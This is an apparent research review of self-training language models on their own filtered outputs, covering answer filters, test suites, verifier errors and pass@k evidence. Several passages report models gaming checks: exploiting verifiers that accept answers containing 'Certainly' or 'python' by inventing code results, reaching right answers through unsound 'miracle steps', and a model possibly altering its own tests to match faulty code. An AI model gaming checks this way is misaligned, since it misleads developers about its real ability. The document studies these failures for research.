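| 1% | 1% | 10% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

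With 32 samples per question, most questions that the model solves 1% of the time never enter the training set. Drawing more samples adds hard questions slowly, since a question with a 0.1% success rate needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

Filtering can leave out a large share of the training questions. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct model-written solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training questions. GPT-J did so badly on GSM8K that its filtered training used only 25% of the questions. The model therefore practises mostly on questions it can already solve, and it has little left to learn from the easiest of them.

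Suppose training on a question changes only the log-odds of answering it correctly, and let a be the model's current accuracy on that question. A small training step then raises accuracy in proportion to a²(1 − a)² if all correct samples are pooled, and to a(1 − a)² if each question gets equal weight. The gain is largest when the model is right half the time in the first case and a third of the time in the second. Singh and colleagues observed the largest gains on questions that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, although the ones it solved less often also improved a little.

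Getting better at easier questions can help a model solve harder ones. In STaR's addition experiments, the model usually did poorly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. But progress stops if practice on the solved questions doesn't help with harder ones.

Zelikman and colleagues tried to remedy this by showing the model the correct answer, a step they call rationalisation. If the model gets a question wrong, it tries again with the right option marked in the prompt and writes reasoning that leads to it. The training example then leaves out the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided. In arithmetic, a single round with this step raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the share of training questions used from about 70% to 87%, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1%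 to 10.7%, after ten additional rounds.

A model that has been shown the answer as a hint can copy it. Suppose that on a five-option question a model without a hint reasons soundly 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. The filter rejects four out of five guesses, so 56% of the accepted answers rest on sound reasoning. If a hint leads every attempt to the right option without improving the reasoning, the filter rejects nothing and the sound share stays at 20%. Hints are given because they may also help the model find a valid argument, but in preliminary experiments Singh and colleagues found that a hint substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning, so they did not use one. Answers written with the solution in view also caused the loss of doubt in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B described earlier.

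Sampling at a higher temperature can also find rare correct answers, but Zelikman and colleagues report that temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently made their models worse. The additional correct answers more often came with bad reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working eventually became meaningless. Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both used 0.7 successfully. Their models were stronger than GPT-J, which Zelikman and colleagues used, so a larger share of the additional correct answers probably came with sound reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also checked the arithmetic in each solution.

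### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even without a hint, a large share of accepted answers can have bad reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its samples, always reaching the right answer, and guesses among four options in the other 80%. The filter accepts all of the first group and a quarter of the second, which is also 20% of all samples. Half of the accepted samples then train the model on bad reasoning, even though the answer key is correct.

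On harder questions, a larger share of the samples that pass the filter have unsound reasoning. If only 1% of samples contain sound reasoning and the rest are guesses, about 26% of samples still pass, and 96% of those are unsound. Hard multiple-choice questions therefore stay in the training set, mostly with unsound reasoning, while hard open-ended ones drop out.

Further rounds can correct this if the questions are new. Each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound reasoning by c/g, where c is the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer and g is the chance that unsound reasoning does. With c = 1 and g = 1/4, 50% of the reasoning in the training data is sound after one round. If the model carries this mix over to new questions, and its unsound reasoning is again right a quarter of the time, the next two rounds raise the share to 80% and then 94%. If the developer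 reuses the same questions and the model has learned the accepted texts exactly, its unsound reasoning also reaches the right answer every time, so g is 1 and the share stays at 50%.

Keeping only correct answers removes reliable shortcuts less effectively than guesses. Suppose careful reasoning reaches the right answer 80% of the time, while recalling the answer from pre-training and inventing a justification works 95% of the time. The odds of careful reasoning relative to recall then fall by about 16% each round, even though accuracy rises.

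Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2024) found this kind of decay in an early study, *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*. They trained CodeLlama-7B to answer questions about images by writing short programs that call image-recognition tools, and kept every program whose output matched the known answer. One faulty program, for a question about a plastic basket, never checked whether the basket was plastic. A program like that can still answer many questions correctly, especially yes-or-no questions.

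The first round of training improved accuracy, but further rounds lowered it, which Khan and colleagues attribute to programs that were right for the wrong reasons. For each question type on which training accuracy was falling, they then corrected one faulty program by hand and showed it to the model as an example when it wrote new programs. Training then remained stable over ten rounds and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 59.2%, although the number of different program structures still fell by almost half. A few corrections were enough, but they came from people who could recognise the faulty reasoning, so this version had an outside teacher for those question types.

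Filtering should be safer in mathematics, because a random guess rarely matches a numerical answer. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If 20% of samples used sound reasoning and the rest were random guesses, 99.6% of the accepted samples would be sound. People who check models' accepted solutions find that a much smaller share are sound, because flawed methods reach the correct answer more often than random guesses do.

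Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned from rewards for correct final answers. They sorted its unsound but correct solutions into six kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
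| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writing the right result after confused work that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless slip | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

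Many miracle steps probably occur because the model has memorized the answer. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the test. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This is only a correlation, and the model may also have narrowed down the answer from clues in the question.

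Larger models make such errors too. Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 32 questions on which every correct answer from the small model had been unsound. Among the larger models' correct answers, 4 of 29 were unsound for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates, from 14% to 48%, are probably higher than on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that tend to produce this kind of error.

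Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used a more ordinary selection and had people check each solution step by step. They ignored minor errors that didn't affect the answer, so some of the harmless slips above wouldn't count. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with difficulty, from school competition problems to olympiad problems, so a filter is least reliable on the questions where a model has most to learn. The share was also higher for general-purpose Llama models than for Qwen models specialised for mathematics. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B on AIME, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made more logical errors.

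A second model can't easily filter out these solutions. GPT-4o and two large open models all did poorly when Wang and colleagues asked them to identify flawed solutions. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests reasoning less directly, by asking another model to infer the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding final answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning can be checked or that it matters to the result.

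Rewarding the reasoning itself helped in experiments by Mang and colleagues. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a list of criteria for each problem, and a smaller model learned to score solutions against it. Training with these scores instead of answer checks reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution among 1,024 samples rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The model trained on these scores made more harmless slips, 118 instead of 67, probably because it wrote out more of its working.

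The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing unsound solutions, because the 0-to-10 scores also carried more information than a yes-or-no check and the criteria came from a much stronger model. Relying on that stronger model makes the method unsuitable for a developer with no external teacher, unless the developer's own model can write equally good criteria.

There is also some evidence that plain answer checking can improve reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. They were 30% more likely to prefer the later explanations to the earlier ones. But they also preferred the later explanations to human-written ones by a wide margin, which the researchers take as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people. Such rankings may depend as much on clear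 writing as on valid reasoning.

### Do filtered rounds add ability?

For a single question, filtering can only redistribute probability among answers the model already gives. If p(y|x) is zero, so is q(y|x). Any new ability must come from training on some questions changing the answers to others. Researchers usually test for this with pass@k at a large k. If the trained model is better with one attempt but the original does as well when both get many, training has mostly made existing ability more reliable. The trained model may have learned something new if it solves problems the original doesn't solve even with many attempts.

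Singh and colleagues found that their trained PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k than the original at every k they tested, although the gap was usually widest at k = 1. In the Gemma experiment, pass@20 also rose in the first round but hardly changed after that. These gains don't necessarily show new mathematical ability, because learning the expected format can also raise pass@k.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, designed a cleaner test using a small programming language for changing text, such as reformatting names and dates. A version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned for this language was given two input-output pairs and had to write a program that would also work on hidden pairs. Running the program gave an exact check with almost no computation, and no stronger model was involved. In each of two rounds, the model attempted new tasks and trained only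 on its own programs that passed the hidden pairs.

The gains became smaller in all four training runs. On average, the share of tasks solved within eight attempts rose by 7.2 and then 1.9 points on an easier set of 200 tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 points on a harder set. With 64 attempts, the model from before the two rounds was ahead:

| | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
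|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the two rounds | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After the two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The table shows one run, but in the other three the earlier model also overtook the trained one at 64 attempts, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200. In the run where Strozzi measured the variety of accepted programs, it had meanwhile risen from 2.8 to 4.1 different programs per solved task. A varied training set therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model will solve a wide range of tasks.

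The evidence for narrowing is fairly strong within this experiment, but the experiment covers only two rounds, one model and one artificial language. The four comparisons also share a single measurement of the earlier model, so they are not fully independent. The earlier model was already fine-tuned, so the result covers only the effect of the two rounds, without a comparison to the general-purpose Qwen3-4B.

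Strozzi's result agrees with a larger body of work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. This training resembles filtered self-distillation, but it continually updates the model on new samples, and common versions also make wrong answers less likely. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way solved more problems than the original models when allowed one attempt per problem, but fewer when allowed many. They found this across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual tasks.

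The main opposing evidence comes from ProRL, a method for much longer training that Liu and colleagues published in the same year. It penalises drift from a reference model, periodically replaces that reference with a newer version, and trains on a wide variety of tasks. According to Strozzi, it raised pass@k across the whole range of k and solved some problems that the original model had never solved. It also succeeded on graph-colouring problems of sizes absent from training. Results from two rounds of filtered fine-tuning can't refute it, because ProRL ran for thousands of steps.

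Strozzi objects that a score of zero may only reflect too few samples. For some types of task in the text-changing language, the model solved none of the three to five examples in the test, but it solved between 5% and 38% in a larger sample. Likewise, a model that fails one problem 64 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The objection weakens claims about individual problems, but it doesn't explain a higher pass@k across a whole test.

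Measurements that favour the original model have weaknesses too. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that original models tend to write longer and less orderly reasoning, so a tight token limit cuts off more of their answers. The limit can create an apparent crossover or hide a real one. Estimates at neighbouring values of k also reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. The paper recommends comparing both models on the same prompts and testing the difference between the curves as a whole.

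Lucky answers also distort pass@k. Random guessing would solve 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts. Wang and colleagues found that flawed reasoning inflates pass@k more than it inflates the score of a single selected answer. An original model that tries many different wrong methods could therefore catch up partly by luck. Luck matters less in Strozzi's experiment, where a program also had to work on hidden examples.

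Replies from 2026 disagree about how to interpret the pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training can't take a model past its original limits, because unsolved problems yield no reward, but argues that training on problems in a suitable order can. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes whether training creates new abilities as debated, and notes that original models already have habits such as backtracking and checking.

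*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can create new abilities by making longer combinations possible. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 40% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 9,500 attempts, so the chance that any of 64 attempts succeeds is less than 1%. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time without having learned any new step. Similarly, STaR's addition model solved many sums of nine and ten digits after training only on shorter ones.

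## What does running the code add, and how accurate must the check be?

A developer can check a program without a known solution to compare it with, by running it and seeing whether it crashes or gives wrong results. Meta's work on Llama 3 was an early large-scale use of this idea. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models became much better at programming when trained on data from a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and in Meta's first experiments, training it on its own generated data didn't help and could make it worse.

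Meta's remedy was to run the code. The procedure had six steps:

1. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of code, so that the problems covered rare topics as well as common ones.
2. It solved each problem in a given programming language and explained its thinking in comments.
3. A parser and a linter, tools that examine code without running it, looked for syntax errors, uninitialised variables, missing imports and similar faults.
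4. The model wrote unit tests, which call the solution with chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Meta ran the tests and the solution together in an isolated environment.
5. If a solution failed at any point, the model received the problem, the faulty code and the error output, and tried again.
6. Meta fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that passed every check, and then began another round with the improved model.

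This produced about a million dialogues, out of 2.7 million synthetic programming examples. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Those problems were presumably harder than average, and without revision they would probably have dropped out of the training set. Revision therefore partly counters the loss of hard questions that plain filtering causes.

Meta doesn't report how the 405B model scored with and without execution feedback, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The same model also wrote both the solutions and the tests, so an error that appeared in both could pass the check. Suppose the model wrote a program that returns 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, when the correct answer is 2.5. If its test also expects 2, the dialogue passes. After a failed test, the model could also change the test to fit its code.

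Tests of this kind are better at removing slips than misconceptions. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are correct, 30 contain a slip and 10 come from misreading the problem. If the tests catch 90% of the slips and none of the misreadings, 73 solutions pass and 82% of those are correct. Misreadings then make up 10 of the 13 remaining errors, up from 10 of 40. Most of the remaining errors are therefore consistent ones, which repeated training is most likely to entrench.

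### Learning from error messages

In Meta's procedure, the model received error messages while revising its code, and then trained on the resulting dialogues. SDPO, the method from Hübotter and colleagues, instead gives the error message to the teacher as privileged context. A typical message reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. If another of the student's attempts at the problem passed, the teacher also receives that program.

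Error messages from running the code can help even when every attempt at a problem fails. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward learns nothing in that case, because it learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, but each failed program can still produce an informative error message.

On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs. Fine-tuning on correct programs that the teacher wrote with the feedback in view gave 42.7%. Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw, in slightly shorter runs:

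| Information in the teacher's prompt | Student's score after training |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| A correct program by the same model, if it had one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's failed attempt | 44.5% |

Adding the failed attempt made the results worse because the teacher stayed too close to it. When the untrained teacher wrote a new program with the failed attempt in view, running it gave the same output as the student's program in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without the attempt in view. Showing a model its own mistake can therefore make it repeat the mistake, even when it also sees evidence that the program failed.

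SDPO also needs a model that can use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher also had to change slowly or not at all. The best score was 48.8% with a frozen teacher and about 50% with two kinds of slowly changing teacher. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually diverged.

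A retest on separate problems by Adhinarta and colleagues suggests that the programming scores probably overstate what the student learned. Privileged context can also teach a model to stop checking its work, although this happened when the context contained worked solutions rather than error messages.

### A strict filter and a lenient one

The clearest evidence on how accurate a filter must be comes from *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. In its main experiment, a model wrote a complete project for the Godot game engine from a one-paragraph description of a game. A project's settings, scenes and scripts refer to each other, so one bad reference or syntax error can stop it from working.

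The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten families of games. In each round, the model wrote eight projects for each of the 111 descriptions, and the filter kept those that launched without error. They added up to two of these per description to the reference projects and fine-tuned the original Qwen3-14B on the enlarged set. They then tested the model on 25 games from four other families: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter.

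| Training data | Projects that launched cleanly | Games with a clean launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| Plus the model's own projects, round 1 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Round 2 | 30.9% | 100% |
| Round 3 | 42.2% | 100% |
| Round 1 with a lenient filter | 8.6% | 84% |
| Reference projects plus 67 exact copies of some of them | 5.6% | 84% |

The lenient filter also opened each project in the engine, but it ignored errors unless the engine itself stopped abnormally. It accepted 887 of the 888 projects from the first round, though only 73 launched cleanly. Each version of the first round added 67 projects to the training set, but 54 of the 67 that the lenient filter let in were broken. Training on those 67 erased the whole gain from the first round.

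Three repetitions of the strict procedure ended at an average of 43.7%, so the overall gain is reliable. But all 815 projects that failed the strict filter in the first round had a syntax error in a script or settings file, so better command of Godot's syntax may account for much of the improvement.

The model improved less on what the filter didn't check. A separate judge, not used in training, counted the game projects that both launched and did what the description asked. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts over the three rounds, but fell from about 57% to 34% of the projects that launched. Their share fell because the filter led to an even larger increase in projects that launched without doing what was asked.

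Besides precision, it also mattered which version of the model wrote the projects. When the researchers replaced the 67 projects from the first round with 67 from a later version, clean launches rose to 22.4% instead of 13.6%. Both sets had passed the same filter and covered the same tasks, so the later projects must have been better in some way the filter didn't measure.

The model also seems to have become more reliable at games it could already build occasionally, rather than able to build new ones. On four of the test games, the model from before the three rounds had no clean launch in 32 attempts, but in 512 new attempts per game it had 3 to 23. The trained model had 6 to 25 clean launches per game in 32 attempts.

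### What a wrong program costs

The same researchers ran a second set of experiments on APPS, the collection of programming problems mentioned earlier. They lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions and then had it write eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems. From these programs they made three training sets of 1,300 each, and they tested the results on 470 other problems:

| Programs added to the training set | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
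|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Programs that passed every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Programs with valid syntax that failed at least one test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

Training only on failing programs left pass@1 unchanged but lowered pass@8 by 3.2 points. The model was correct as often on average, but it solved fewer problems within eight attempts. A developer who tracked only pass@1 would have missed this entrenchment, which narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Drift and sharpening have a similar effect. Losing that range matters in later rounds because a filter can keep only correct programs that the model still writes. The experiment covers a single round, so it doesn't show whether pass@8 would keep falling.

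Failing programs didn't raise pass@1 here, but programs that passed at least half the tests raised it by 2.1 points. The gains from Apple's simple self-distillation, which improved six models without checking their programs, may therefore have come partly from correct and nearly correct programs. The models and settings differ, though, so this doesn't rule out Apple's explanation that altered sampling caused the gains.

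To measure the cost of wrong programs more precisely, the researchers fixed the number of programs and the problems they covered, and varied only the share that passed every test:

| Share of correct programs | Gain in pass@1, in points | Gain if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

Averaged over 23 training runs, the gain is close to proportional to the share of programs in the training set that are correct. A set in which half the programs are correct gives about half the gain of a fully correct set.

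This is better than the theory in the previous section would suggest. Let π be the share of correct samples in the training set and a the model's current accuracy on a question. If the correct and incorrect samples both come from the model itself, the first training step moves the parameters in the direction

π ∇log a + (1 − π) ∇log(1 − a) = (π − a) / (a(1 − a)) · ∇a

This direction raises accuracy if π is greater than a and lowers it if π is smaller. When they are equal, the training set has the same mix as unfiltered samples, and the gradient is zero as before. The model's accuracy on APPS was about 20%, and probably higher on the training problems it had solved. Training on a set with 25% correct programs should therefore have improved accuracy little, and training on a set with none should have reduced it.

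One likely reason for the difference is that the formula describes the training questions, while the researchers tested the model on new ones. Wrong programs fail in many ways and have less in common than correct ones, so they may teach the model little that carries over to other problems. If this explanation is right, the proportional rule should no longer hold when the wrong programs all share the same mistake.

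### Which of a filter's mistakes matter

A filter can accept a wrong program (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The researchers compared the effects of these errors on APPS, using training sets of 944 programs. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered pass@1 by 1.58 points. Withholding three quarters of the correct programs and drawing all 944 from the rest changed it by only 0.03 points. Even replacing a quarter of the correct programs with exact copies of others did not measurably lower pass@1.

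Correct programs are therefore largely interchangeable in this experiment, and a filter can reject most of them without harm. But the researchers drew 48 programs per problem and kept the number of examples per problem the same, so no problem disappeared from the training set. They also hid programs regardless of style or method.

False negatives can do harm when they remove every answer to a problem. Besides running code, Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 score some programming answers for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. This lowered benchmark scores at first, mainly because it removed too many answers to difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, which fixed the problem. Rejecting many correct answers seems safe only if the filter still leaves enough correct answers to hard problems and enough variety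 among them.

False negatives also matter more in reinforcement learning, where a rejected answer counts against the model instead of going unused. If all eight of a model's attempts are correct but the verifier rejects one, the rejected attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each, because GRPO subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. If the verifier made no mistakes, all eight advantages would be zero.

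When the researchers repeated the APPS comparison with GRPO, false negatives did do more damage during training. The correct verifier scored the model's attempts on the training problems at 0.696 after training without verifier errors, 0.629 after training with a quarter of wrong programs accepted, and 0.608 after training with a quarter of correct programs rejected. On new problems, the difference between the two kinds of error was too uncertain to show which did more damage.

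Answer-checking programs in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one in an unexpected format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that they have precision of at least 99% and recall of 86% to 93%. Test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs, which is the more harmful error in filtered fine-tuning. These results favour answer keys over test suites as filters for self-distillation.

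### How good must a filter be in theory?

Theories of imperfect filters give different thresholds, depending on whether training starts from scratch or continues from an existing model.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a new classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. It learns from labels that another model produced, a share p of which are wrong. A filter accepts each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the new classifier becomes perfectly accurate if

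p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly inaccurate if p is above that value. Rearranged, the condition is pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that more than half of the accepted labels must be correct. For example, suppose 70% of the labels are wrong and the filter accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, 66% of the accepted labels are correct and training succeeds. If it accepts 50% of the wrong ones, only 44% are correct and training fails completely.

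The threshold is sharp because the theory assumes two classes and unlimited data, so the classifier learns whichever label is in the majority. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can be the most common without being the majority. The theory also assumes that the filter judges each example independently.

Experiments by Feng and colleagues on real networks are less extreme, but they support the idea that an imperfect filter can be good enough. The researchers trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its most probable answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When they searched for 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate with the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%. A filter was needed because the network's own probabilities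 didn't reliably identify its better answers. A more capable model can be a worse filter. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries, using Llama 3 to select among them gave worse results than using Llama 2 itself.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse reinforcement learning with GRPO, which continues from an existing model. The outcome depends on

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

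If P is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes over time according to

dP/dt = −η (J/σ) P²(1 − P)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and errors by the verifier only slow this down. When J is zero, the model drifts. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. The filter only has to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones.

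The first-step formula for filtered fine-tuning gives the same condition, because π is greater than a exactly when J is positive. The filter in the introduction shows how much this condition differs from a majority rule. It accepted 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J was 0.8. On hard problems, where only 3% of answers were correct, its precision was 22%. Training a new classifier on labels of that quality would fail under the first theory. But for an existing model, the filter raises the share of correct answers from 3% to 22%, so training should still help.

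Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by adding random errors to the test results while they trained Qwen2.5-3B to program. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But equal values of J didn't give equal results within a limited training run. According to Gupta and Joshi, at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. This seems to conflict with the GRPO experiment on APPS, where false negatives did more damage during training, so it isn't clear which kind of error is worse in reinforcement learning.

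The theory also predicts that false negatives slow learning most towards the end of training. If a model is right 99% of the time, a verifier that rejects every wrong answer and 10% of correct ones will penalise 10 wrong answers and 99 correct ones in 1,000 attempts.

### Random errors and errors that a model can exploit

The analysis by Rad and colleagues depends on the errors being random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that random errors do limited damage. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and sometimes reversed the test results for all attempts at a problem. Reversing them up to 20% of the time lowered performance by less than one point, 30% lowered it by about two points, and 40% lowered it substantially. These estimates are uncertain, and the data at 20% are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

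The pattern of errors mattered even when the rate was the same. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for 10% of problems, the final score was 0.883, about the same as the 0.884 without errors. When they instead reversed 10% of individual test results, the final score fell to 0.852. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. In single runs, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests.

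Real verifiers make the same mistake every time they meet the same kind of answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared this kind of error with random error. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a verifier that made chosen mistakes. The table gives each model's accuracy afterwards, according to a correct verifier:

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
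|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

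The models got around the verifier that rejected a formatting mark by writing their answers differently. They also learned to exploit the verifiers that accepted answers containing particular words. When the word was "Certainly", they mostly kept reasoning correctly and added it at the start. But when it was "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its result, so their accuracy collapsed.

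Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common a phrase is before training and whether answers containing it tend to be right. OLMo3-7B used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers, and these were right less often than average. When the verifier accepted any answer with that phrase, the model ended up repeating its instructions, and its accuracy fell to about 2%. Answers containing "let me verify" were also right less often, but they made up only 5.9% of the total. The model stopped using that phrase before it could become common, and accuracy reached 89%.

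The initial error rate therefore didn't predict the damage well. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors on only one side, although the one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes. An exploit also has to work reliably for models to learn it. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't learn the trick.

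Using a correct verifier in one of every ten steps largely removed the harm from "Certainly" and from near-correct answers. Preventing the collapse with "python" required a correct verifier in every second step.

These experiments used reinforcement learning, but filtering a model's own answers can also reinforce an exploit, just as it can reinforce a pet phrase. If a trick always passes the filter, honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix of answers that pass, three rounds raise the trick's share of answers from 10% to 93%. The rise would be slower if the honest attempts improved between rounds.

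Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion from their survey, that the harm depends more on whether a model can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Common test suites accept a considerable number of wrong programs. The available measurements count different things, so the rates aren't directly comparable:

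| Test suite | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short Python functions | Fall in pass@k with 80 times as many tests | up to 28.9% |
| MBPP, basic Python problems | Passing programs that fail a larger set of tests | 15.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bugs in real software | Sampled tasks where an automated search found a wrong fix that passes | 28.5% |
| R2E-Gym, similar tasks for training | The same | at least 25.0% |

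The HumanEval, SWE-bench and R2E-Gym figures come from studies that Gupta and Joshi summarise. The MBPP figure comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). MBPP has about three tests per problem, compared with about 105 in the larger set.

Larger test sets also contain mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward in one model's training but failed the larger set. About 48% were wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

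To see how weak tests affect training, Zhang also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP problems, one with the original tests and one with the larger set. The copy with the original tests appeared to do 8.37 points better during training. On new problems it did 0.20 points worse, and the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. The weak tests therefore inflated the training score but did little measurable harm to the model.

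The proportional rule from APPS would predict a loss of about this size. If 15% of the accepted programs fail the larger tests and half of those are actually wrong, the original tests have a precision of about 93%. Training improved the models by 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems, so losing 7% of that gain would lower scores by around 0.2 points. The match may be a coincidence, since the rule comes from filtered fine-tuning rather than GRPO.

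The wrong programs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. On the problem that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model already made, without teaching it to make more of them. Two other small models gave similar results, but 400 training steps may be too few for a model to discover an exploit.

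The wrong programs were also concentrated in problems with weak tests, where 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. A developer can find most of these weakly tested problems before training by sampling only 16 programs per problem and running both sets of tests. This check predicted well which problems would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi add that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewards for wrong programs.

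Weak tests are likely to do more harm on hard problems, because any filter's precision falls when few of the model's answers are correct.

Having a language model write stronger tests doesn't reliably repair a weak test suite. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote for this purpose were defective and rejected the known correct fix. A filter that uses such a test may accept no correct program, in which case the coding problem drops out of the training set.

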